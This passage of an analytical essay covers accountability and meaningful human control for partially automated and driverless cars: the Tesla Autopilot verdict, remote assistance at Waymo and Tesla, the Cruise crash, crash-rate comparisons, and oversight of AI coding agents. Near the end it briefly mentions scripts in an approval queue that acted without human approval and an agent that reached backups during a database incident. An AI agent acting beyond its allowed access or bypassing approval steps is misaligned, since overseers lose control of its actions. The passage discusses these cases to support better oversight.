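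Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee alone was to blame, that the car wasn't defective, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, said Tesla had put Autopilot on the road before it was safe. Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

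Business groups set out much of Tesla's case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it. The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features:

- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching;
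- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The brief replies that none of these was customary in 2019, and that the braking feature could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. It adds that a company needn't warn people about obvious dangers, such as driving while looking for a phone. It also argues that companies will add fewer safety features if juries punish them for adding one but not three more.

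General Motors' Super Cruise weakens the argument about custom. It had been on sale since 2017, used a camera to monitor the driver's eyes, and worked only on mapped highways, so two of the three features were practical even if most cars lacked them. The warning about imaginary hazards is a better argument, but it applies only to the third feature.

Tesla's strongest argument is about causation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might still have dropped his phone and bent down. But a driver who knows the car isn't steering has a much stronger reason to watch the road. Nobody can test what McGee would have done, so it was reasonable to leave the question to a jury.

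The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) focuses on the punitive damages, arguing that Florida doesn't allow them where the manufacturer followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, and was less at fault than someone else. It relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. It also points out that the plaintiffs' claims rested on *strict liability*, under which a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, whereas punitive damages require something much worse than carelessness.

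That last point is sound, because the jury's 33% is a share of legal responsibility and doesn't by itself show that anyone at Tesla deserves blame. But some of the foundation's other evidence also helps the plaintiffs. The foundation says Tesla studied driver engagement and changed Autopilot to reduce misuse, which suggests Tesla knew about the misuse. It also cites compliance with SAE International's standards. If this means the levels of automation, a compliant Level 2 car can still let a driver use Autopilot where there are stop signs.

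The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would be about $128 million, a large reduction, if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, but more than the jury awarded if it counts the full $129 million.

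Electrek, which has followed Tesla's court cases closely, argues against a reduction. It values the verdict because a jury saw internal evidence, compared Tesla's marketing with what Autopilot did, and made the company pay for the difference. A company could treat ordinary compensation as a business cost more easily than a $200 million penalty. However, a penalty imposed more than six years after the crash gives engineers little guidance about which feature they should have added.

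If the verdict stands, the driver and the company will share legal responsibility. There is no gap in culpability, since McGee had no good excuse and Tesla knew about this kind of misuse. Moral accountability nearly failed, because the plaintiffs needed an independent researcher to recover crash data that Tesla had said didn't exist.

The underlying dispute between the parties is whether there was a gap in active responsibility. Tesla can cite its warnings, while the plaintiffs can cite 23 strikeouts that led only to a short interruption. There was no gap in public accountability in the strict sense, because under self-certification no official had approved Autopilot, so there was no decision to explain.

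### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take most of the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which operators took much of the blame for misreading the situation. A light on their control panel had misled them into thinking that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had been sent the command to close.

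The concept contains two claims, one about how much control a person had and one about how much blame they received. The second fits Vasquez well. Prosecutors charged no one else, although the people who removed her colleague and failed to check the recordings had also made the crash more likely. Blaming her didn't completely protect Uber's reputation, since the NTSB severely criticised the company's safety culture and Arizona suspended its testing.

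The first claim fits her less well. She had working brakes, a clear view, relevant training and probably enough time. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data contradicted her. If she had been telling the truth, she would have been an almost perfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Uber required operators to record events on the tablet, and even a two-second glance could have used up most of the time available to save Herzberg.

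McGee is a poor example of the concept. He chose the road, kept his foot on the accelerator and had recently received a warning. He also didn't bear all the blame, because the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. The concept describes Tesla's legal strategy better than it describes the result. Marquette University Law School explains that the company had tried to blame drivers in earlier cases, sometimes successfully. In those cases the injured person was usually the driver. Benavides and Angulo had neither agreed to use Autopilot nor ignored a warning, so Tesla couldn't answer their claim by pointing to their own mistakes.

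### Blame for crashes that drivers could not avoid

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked members of the public to judge crashes in which a partially automated car needed its driver to take over immediately. Participants assessed the driver's ability to prevent the crash and attributed responsibility to the driver, the car and the manufacturer.

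Participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is closer to Elish's idea than either real case, because there was no television show or dropped phone to explain the blame. Beckers and colleagues want the public to learn more about how hard it is to supervise automation. Their own result casts doubt on that remedy, because participants already understood something of the difficulty and still blamed the driver.

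How people judge a crash described to them may not predict what a jury will do. Jurors in the Key Largo case also assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, but McGee had behaved much worse than a driver who can't react in time, and the jurors had heard about the strikeouts and the marketing. Perhaps people will hold a company responsible once they are shown the particular decisions it made, but a news report published the day after a crash rarely includes those decisions.

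### Does the phone settle it?

A common reply is that this matters little for these two drivers, because someone who looks at a phone while responsible for a moving car deserves blame whatever the design.

Research on vigilance doesn't excuse Vasquez or McGee. Vasquez put her phone in the console before setting off, and the show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't simply drift. Dozens of uneventful trips may have taught her that watching a show was safe, and the NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That makes her behaviour easier to understand, but she knew that her employer banned it and that watching the road was her job.

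The reply is wrong if it assumes that blaming the driver more means blaming everyone else less. If a lifeguard falls asleep, the pool manager who cut the number of lifeguards from two to one may still have been reckless. Uber and Tesla also had less reason than most to be surprised by inattentive drivers. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones, and McGee's Tesla had recorded his inattention 23 times. A company that knows about such misconduct has to account for it in its design.

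The phrase "whatever the design" also implies that the design had no effect on what the driver did. That is more plausible for McGee, since people drop phones in ordinary cars too, than for Vasquez. Hardly anyone could watch television for a third of a journey while steering a car through a city, but Uber's system did the steering for Vasquez.

Punishing the driver can still be fair, and it may deter some people. But Vasquez started her show even though Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using phones.

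## Driverless fleets and remote staff

When a car has no driver, some of the driver's work passes to people in offices, who may be on another continent. The Tempe operator had to watch the road for hours and could brake the car, but most remote staff see a car only after it has requested help, and they can't brake it.

### Three remote jobs

A remote driver steers and brakes a vehicle from somewhere else, while a remote assistant only advises its software. *Fleet supervision* means running the whole service, including deciding how many cars to send out, keeping enough staff to help them, and dealing with crashes.

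| Job | What the worker sees | What they decide | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | Video and vehicle data, slightly delayed | Steering, speed and braking | One car, while the connection holds |
| Remote assistant | What the car sends with its request | An answer or a suggested path, which the software may reject | Usually nothing directly |
| Fleet supervisor | How many cars are running and how busy the staff are | How many cars and staff to have in service | Some or all of the service |

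In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can't steer, brake or accelerate them. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, gave the clearest description of fleet supervision, saying that it tracks how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if there are too few assistants.

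Remote assistance has the same weakness as a take-over request, because the software has to detect that it needs help. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petition NHTSA opened in October, alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. NHTSA has not yet ruled on it. If a car has misjudged the speed limit and detects nothing wrong, it will not request help, so no remote assistant will know about the error.

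### Waymo's assistants

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is one assistant for about 43 cars, or roughly 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant spends on duty. Assistants answer requests from cars rather than each watching 43 of them. A request goes to whoever is free, the exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant moves on to another car. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

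About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and an overseas one. At 30 mph, a car covers 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.4 metres in the longer one. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises the overseas staffing partly because of this delay. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal to a remote driver, but much less to an assistant who takes several seconds to read and answer a question. The office also objects, more persuasively, that the overseas assistants hold Philippine driving licences, so Waymo's own training has to teach them American traffic rules.

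Assistants based in the United States make mistakes too. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

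All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the car can check the advice independently. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. In Austin, the software had sent the question because it couldn't determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car had stopped correctly, and the remote assistant's answer set it moving again. Like the technical supervisor in German law, the assistant could judge only from what the vehicle transmitted.

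Many cars in a fleet can also need help at the same time. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymos. If about 70 assistants were on duty then too, there were about 23 stalled cars for each of them. A team large enough to handle scattered requests may be too small when one event affects half the fleet. Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, to handle crashes, talk to police and arrange towing, but it did not tell Markey how many people are on it.

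### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto. They answer requests from a queue and can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. Unlike Waymo's assistants, they can also drive the car as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can start driving only when the car is stationary and can't drive it faster than 10 mph.

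Tesla gave Markey no figures for staff numbers or delay. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time, which is enough to hit a post.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three known crashes with a remote operator driving:

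- In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026 another operator in Austin hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026 an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was sitting in the car in both Austin crashes. Each time, the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator with a worse view of the kerb took control.

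*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the total had reached five by late November, four of them in 2026. In four of the five, the operator took over after the car had stopped or become unable to continue.

Companies file crash reports only after crashes, so Tesla's reports can't include remote interventions that prevented one. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in those reports ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026) repeats the point in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its operators intervene, so outsiders can't tell whether they have rescued thousands of cars without a collision or only a few. Markey's office found that none of the other six companies would disclose this either.

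The reports also make it hard to tell who was driving. Tesla recorded its driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a person was driving. This may not be an attempt to mislead, because companies must report any crash in which the system was on within the previous 30 seconds. In two of the five crashes, however, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator, and the operator appears only in the written account. The federal database has no field for who was in control at the moment of impact, and its "remote" category covers both driving and giving advice. *Rise of the machines*, a study of driverless crashes (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), recommends that NHTSA fix both problems.

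Tesla had kept those accounts secret until May 2026. Who was driving will matter more as the company adds Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel for someone at the scene to use.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the taxi hit her too. The taxi stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over while she was still underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that it dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

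Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, but here it depended on the car correctly detecting what it had hit and where that person was. According to IoT World Today, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and stopped to find out what had happened.

Remote staff can help at that point if the car waits for them. When a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane. The NTSB found that an assistant called 911 before directing the car to the kerb. However, Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed the collision, so a similar mistake remains possible.

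On 3 October 2023, Cruise staff briefed officials, including people from NHTSA and the San Francisco mayor's office. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. By Cruise's account of the investigation, nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that technical problems kept some regulators from seeing the part of the video that showed the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that the video it saw did not show the dragging, according to Luu's condensed version of the investigators' report.

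Cruise didn't correct its press statement either. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Quinn Emanuel attributed this to a "myopic" concern with showing that a human driver had caused the first collision. A human driver had caused it, and that fact favoured Cruise.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. In December the California Public Utilities Commission, which also issues driverless permits, ordered Cruise to explain why it had not mentioned the dragging or provided video, InsideEVs reports. Cruise (2024) offered the commission a settlement in January. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive, and NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise over its incomplete crash reporting.

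The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and General Motors are both clients of the firm, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The report's criticism of Cruise is therefore easier to trust than its finding about intent, since a law firm has little reason to exaggerate its client's failings.

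Intent matters for blame but much less for public accountability. The DMV had let these cars onto the streets and had to be able to tell residents whether that was still a good decision. Cruise had the video, and the DMV could have suspended the permit on the first day, but the suspension came three weeks later. The software's complexity doesn't explain the delay, because someone at Cruise only had to tell the DMV that the car had moved off with a woman underneath it.

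### The case for safety over control

Cruise's failures don't show that driverless cars crash more often than people do. Human drivers get drunk, fall asleep and read messages. If driverless fleets crash much less often, insisting on a human driver would lead to more injuries, which would be hard to justify to the people injured.

The best evidence for this comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

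A direct comparison with human drivers would have been unfair to Waymo, because companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that weren't crashes, didn't happen on public roads, happened with the automation off, or lacked a usable description, which left 736. All three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, counting "maybe" as yes.

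After exclusions, the researchers had 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles. They calculated the human crash rate by dividing crashes in state police records by federal estimates of miles driven.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
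| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while people drove nearly as much in Los Angeles as in Phoenix, so the overall rates weight the cities differently. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at their usual rates, they would have had about 192 crashes, or 3.84 per million miles. Waymo's rate is still 67% lower than that.

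Deciding which crashes to count was subjective, but only large errors would reverse the result. The researchers rejected 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, and about 128 of those would have to be counted for Waymo's rate to reach the human rate. If the researchers had counted only the 25 crashes they were sure about, Waymo's rate would have fallen to 0.50.

The evidence on serious harm is weaker. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. No Waymo crash killed anyone, but at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none.

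Waymo also supplied its own mileage, and the data end in 2024, before much of its expansion. The data for human drivers covered larger areas than Waymo served. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so the result can't be extended to other companies. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

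Crash-rate comparisons also depend on which human drivers they include. Walford cites a Hunter College analysis that found Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes to be 1.5 times that of New York's taxi and other for-hire drivers. Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. Professional drivers are a fairer comparison for a taxi than a population that includes drunk drivers, but the Hunter result may partly reflect differences between New York's streets and those Waymo drives on.

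The evidence on ordinary crashes clearly favours Waymo. On these figures, average human drivers would have had about 128 more crashes than Waymo's software did. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants officials to judge these cars over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video".

### Who answers for the remaining crashes

This is a good argument against requiring a person at the wheel, but a much weaker one against requiring meaningful human control, which engineers, fleet supervisors and regulators can have over a driverless car.

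A low crash rate also does not settle who must explain a particular crash. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Someone injured in one of those ten can accept that the fleet prevents many crashes and still ask why this car hit them.

Some faults don't show up in crash rates. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that school year when a Waymo illegally passed a school bus. Waymo recalled its cars' software, but *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) reports that more incidents followed in January. A fleet could keep doing this without affecting its crash rate until one of its cars hit a child. Someone has to be responsible for noticing the pattern, repairing the software and checking that the repair worked.

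The rate also measures the software and its remote staff together. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that safety should be judged for the two combined. If Waymo halved its remote staff or gave them harder questions, the 2021 to 2024 figures might no longer apply, and outsiders might not know about the change.

The safety argument depends on companies disclosing information. Teoh and colleagues could make their comparison only because Waymo published its mileage and companies had described their crashes. Releasing its crash accounts helped Tesla, because they showed that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

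Holding a company accountable can still lead to deaths if it keeps safer cars off the road. Publishing mileage is a small burden on a company, but suspending a fleet puts its passengers back into cars with human drivers. If Cruise's cars were safer than those drivers, this would have been a serious objection to suspending the fleet. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, but without adequate mileage figures they couldn't calculate a crash rate or tell whether San Francisco's streets became safer or more dangerous when the cars left.

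## Proposals for restoring control, in vehicles and in other AI systems

Proposals for restoring control mostly try to reunite knowledge, power and responsibility in the same people. *Meaningful human control*, by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, gives the most detailed design requirements. It turns tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can build into a system, and applies these properties to two invented cases.

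One example is a car that steers, brakes and reacts to traffic while a driver supervises it constantly. The car does not check whether the driver is watching, and its manufacturer advertises how much it can do alone. The other is a program that screens job applicants. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and the program uses their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to score them for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on videos and annual performance reviews of the employer's current staff. The employer sets a pass mark, and the program lists everyone who reached it. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody receives an explanation of them.

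### Four design properties

The first property is an explicit domain of morally relevant situations. An operational design domain covers where a system *can* work, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add where it *ought* to work. For example, people can injure someone with a hammer, but they ought to use it on nails. The car's designers would have to state how they weigh safety against travel time and the independence of older people, and then build in limits, such as a digital fence that keeps the car out of certain areas. In the hiring example, the employer may want less discrimination and a more diverse workforce, while applicants want some say in how they present themselves. But a program trained on current staff may learn to prefer applicants who resemble those staff. Stating the aim in advance would give somebody a reason to test for this bias. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit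 that moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and can't express many of them in numbers. People may also have to decide that a situation is unsuitable for AI.

Secondly, people and the machine need compatible representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. In the supervised car, a mismatch can cause mode confusion. Designers also have to decide how much the car should represent about other people. A pedestrian's position and path may be enough, or the software may need to estimate their age and intentions. In hiring, competence is the difficult concept to represent. If the program measures "teamwork" by how often someone smiles, and the employer means something else by the word, the employer learns very little from a high score.

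The third property matches responsibility to ability and authority. It uses a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The supervising driver has full authority, since she may brake whenever she likes, but she becomes less able to control the car as her attention drifts. If a warning comes in the last second, she still has full authority but almost no ability to use it. A hiring manager who signs the program's list without assessing the candidates is in much the same position.

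The last property is an explicit two-way link between the machine's actions and people's decisions. The *forward link* requires people who make morally significant decisions to know that they are responsible for the effects, even when a machine carries them out. The *backward link* requires that an investigator can readily find the human decisions behind any outcome. An engineer who chose how late the car's warning sounds would have to understand what that choice could do to a driver, and record the choice. A rejected applicant could find out who decided to score facial expressions and who set the pass mark. This property is stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires only one person with the right knowledge and sense of responsibility.

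Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, and a system with all four might still serve an unethical purpose. They don't say how much of each property is enough. An assessor could score the properties, much as the evaluation cascade scores tracing, but would still have to choose the threshold.

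The forward link may also weaken as automation improves. The simulator study in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* based its questionnaire on these properties. Individual participants wrote that they felt less responsible on a monotonous straight road, or when the car could clearly complete a manoeuvre without them. One felt more responsible because the system was new and hard to trust. Designers could keep drivers feeling responsible by making them intervene more often, but the researchers warn that this may conflict with safety.

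### Calvert's principles

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) looks beyond the person and the machine. Its nine principles draw on a review of work on weapons, driving and healthcare, and on consultations with six experts about related theories. Several restate tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal control. Under others, designers should involve the people a system affects, define how person and machine share the work, and keep evaluating and updating both after launch.

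The main addition is redundancy, a second safeguard in case the first fails. Calvert notes that the theory of meaningful human control did not previously include it. For a vehicle, the safeguard might be a remote supervisor who can step in when neither the driver nor the software can handle the situation. Calvert's own example is a program that diagnoses patients. A doctor reviews each diagnosis before treatment, the program alerts the doctor when its confidence is low, and everyone involved agrees beforehand whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible.

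That last step is valuable because organisations often postpone it until something goes wrong. But the doctor's review could become a formality, like the hiring manager's signature, and Calvert offers no test for whether it has. Calvert describes the framework as guidance that each field must fill in, and has not tried it on a working system.

Calvert also answers a more basic challenge from the engineer Mary Cummings, who argues that people make mistakes and that society should certify machines for tasks they perform better than people. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, because the certifier is a person with a role in the system. This reply is fair if the certifier understands what the machine does and is accountable for the decision, rather than only checking that the paperwork is complete.

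### What eleven experts proposed

Certification also came up at the Delft workshop that Simeon Calvert and Arkady Zgonnikov describe in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*. The 11 participants came from universities, research institutes, industry and government. They named eight problems:

1. Drivers often lack meaningful control at Levels 2 and 3.
2. Automated cars cause unfamiliar kinds of crash, for instance when their strict rule-following surprises the driver behind.
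3. Manufacturers overstate what their systems can do, and manufacturers, regulators and drivers mistrust and misunderstand one another.
4. Driving lessons and tests don't prepare people to supervise automation.
5. Cars have too few backups for human failure.
6. Responsibility is unclear when the system is driving but needs a person to intervene.
7. Laws are vague, and regulators interpret them differently.
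8. Competition pushes products onto the market faster than regulation can follow.

The participants suggested three remedies. *Learning communities* would bring governments, manufacturers and researchers together to share what they know, preferably about a single use such as trucking or public transport. *Continuous driver assessment* would add regular checks, short training modules and simulator sessions to the one-off driving test, and would change as the software changed. *Dynamic certification* would assess how a vehicle behaves and reassess it when an update affects that behaviour.

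Calvert and Zgonnikov don't say who would pay for, run or enforce any of these proposals. The table gives one plausible arrangement, based on the powers the parties already have.

| Proposal | Who could run it | Who could pay | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning communities | A transport ministry or road authority | Member companies, with public money for researchers and road users' groups | Nobody, unless regulators make membership a condition of approval |
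| Continuous driver assessment | The driver licensing agency | Manufacturers, who would pass the cost on to buyers | The agency through the licence, or the manufacturer by locking the feature |
| Certification after updates | The vehicle approval authority | Manufacturers, through fees | The authority, by blocking an update or withdrawing approval |

Assessing drivers after every software update would be expensive. If a check cost €50, assessing a million drivers once a year would cost €50 million, and assessing them after monthly updates would cost €600 million a year. It would make more sense to assess drivers only after updates that change what they have to do.

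Certification is slow compared with software updates. The Dutch authority took eighteen months to approve one system, and a company that updates monthly would release eighteen versions in that time. Certifying each version at that pace would require mostly automatic tests, and developers could tune the software to pass them. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the regulator would probably also need new legal powers to hold back an update.

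The workshop is weak evidence for these remedies. The organisers chose the participants, opened with a presentation on meaningful human control, and then asked small groups where it was lacking. The participants were therefore very likely to conclude that cars need more of it. They broadly agreed on every point but didn't rank the problems, so their answers don't help decide whether to spend money on training or on backups. Nobody tested a remedy. For most of the eight problems, crash investigations and driving experiments are much better evidence.

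Calvert, Johnsen and George are more specific about enforcement in *Automated Vehicles*. They want governments and regulators to take the lead, and suggest requiring manufacturers and road authorities to build meaningful human control into their work and report on it in an action plan. After a crash, investigators could compare the plan with what happened. This would cost little, but a company could write an excellent plan and ignore it unless someone also checked compliance before a crash.

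### What aircraft and metros do differently

Some industries have had versions of these remedies for decades. Calvert and colleagues' comparison of transport systems gives an accident rate of 1.08 per million flights for crewed aviation. They attribute this record partly to gradual automation developed with its users, systematic training, thorough incident reporting and support from control centres. Simulator training prepares pilots for rare failures, crews learn from each other's near misses through incident reports, and controllers on the ground can notice what a busy crew has missed. Aviation also takes many other precautions, so the accident rate can't show how much each of these measures contributes.

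The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show the limits of these protections. Sensor faults affected a new automatic control system that the pilots did not understand and had not known was installed. Despite years of professional training, they were in the same position as a driver whose car has been updated overnight. Their training could not prepare them for the system because the manufacturer had left it out.

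Control rooms aren't enough either. Calvert and colleagues cite studies that found accident rates roughly 100 times higher for uncrewed aircraft than for piloted general aircraft, and blame mainly poor control systems and displays. In shipping, a review of 100 accidents concluded that autonomous ships would probably run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would have worse consequences with nobody on board to deal with them. The same concern applies to a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian.

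Driverless metros take a different approach, running on tracks separated from other traffic by fences and tunnels. This makes driving much easier to automate, because the software does not have to handle road users such as cyclists. Double doors keep passengers on the platform away from the trains, and control room staff monitor the service continuously. In 2018 there were 64 driverless metros in 42 cities, on 1,026 kilometres of line, and Copenhagen's has run around the clock since 2009. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident caused primarily by a failure of the automation, although they say that data on minor incidents is limited.

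Ordinary roads are hard to run this way because people need to walk across them, cycle along them, park on them and turn into their driveways. A metro operator can also manage the trains, stations and control room as one system, and so can usually say who was in charge of what. On a road, manufacturers, councils, drivers and other road users each make some of the decisions. A pilot at cruising altitude often has minutes to work on a fault that would leave a driver only seconds. Most near misses on the road also go unreported, except perhaps in a manufacturer's private logs.

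Parts of the approach can still work where one organisation runs a whole service on limited routes. Buses in their own lanes and lorries on a fixed freight route are the best candidates, which supports the workshop's idea of organising learning communities around particular uses.

### AI without a licence or a regulator

Many AI systems outside transport have no trained operator and don't need an authority's approval before use. *Coding agents*, AI systems that write and change software with little human help, are a useful comparison because anyone can use one, whatever their skill.

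Take-over time matters much less for their users than for drivers, because a developer can spend an hour checking a change, run tests on it and often undo it later. Users' lack of knowledge is a bigger problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing such agents, found that users may produce software they cannot evaluate but are still responsible for. It concludes that leaving the final approval to the user does not establish meaningful responsibility.

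The contracts make this mismatch worse. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines 121 documents covering four coding tools and the rules that apply to them. The terms of one tool, Cursor, make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. Yet its documentation says the tool can evaluate a change itself and record an approval if the risk is below a level that a person set earlier. Across the documents, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether a user had carried out the check the terms require. An approval shows only that a person or program approved the change, just as a hand on a steering wheel doesn't show that the driver is paying attention. They point out that this weakness is older than AI, since human reviewers have long approved code without recording what they understood.

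Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes a practical rule, which is to assign responsibility only where control exists. An organisation would apply it before anything goes wrong, roughly as follows:

1. List everyone it intends to hold accountable, and the exact actions each can authorise, change, stop or reverse.
2. Test those powers with the person's real account, since a demonstration by an administrator with wider access proves nothing.
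3. Check that the person also has the information, tools and time to use them.
4. If responsibility exceeds control, either give the person what is missing or move the responsibility to whoever has it.

The testing matters because a safeguard can be in place without working. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that only a human could approve, but an audit later found that some scripts went ahead without approval when a component was missing. The simplest check is to reject an action and see whether it still happens.

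Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for the rule is thin. The rule rests on the four properties and on interviews with Tesla users, and no strong study supports it. The work on coding agents therefore applies the theory to a new field but doesn't independently confirm it.

Several protections from transport have close equivalents in software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly, watching the agent work and reviewing the result. Limits resemble an operational design domain and don't depend on anyone staying alert. For example, one developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. The nearest equivalent to a metro's separated track is an isolated copy of the system, where an agent can make mistakes without touching real data. Isolation fails if the agent can also reach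 the backups, as happened in a database incident that Jarmak describes.

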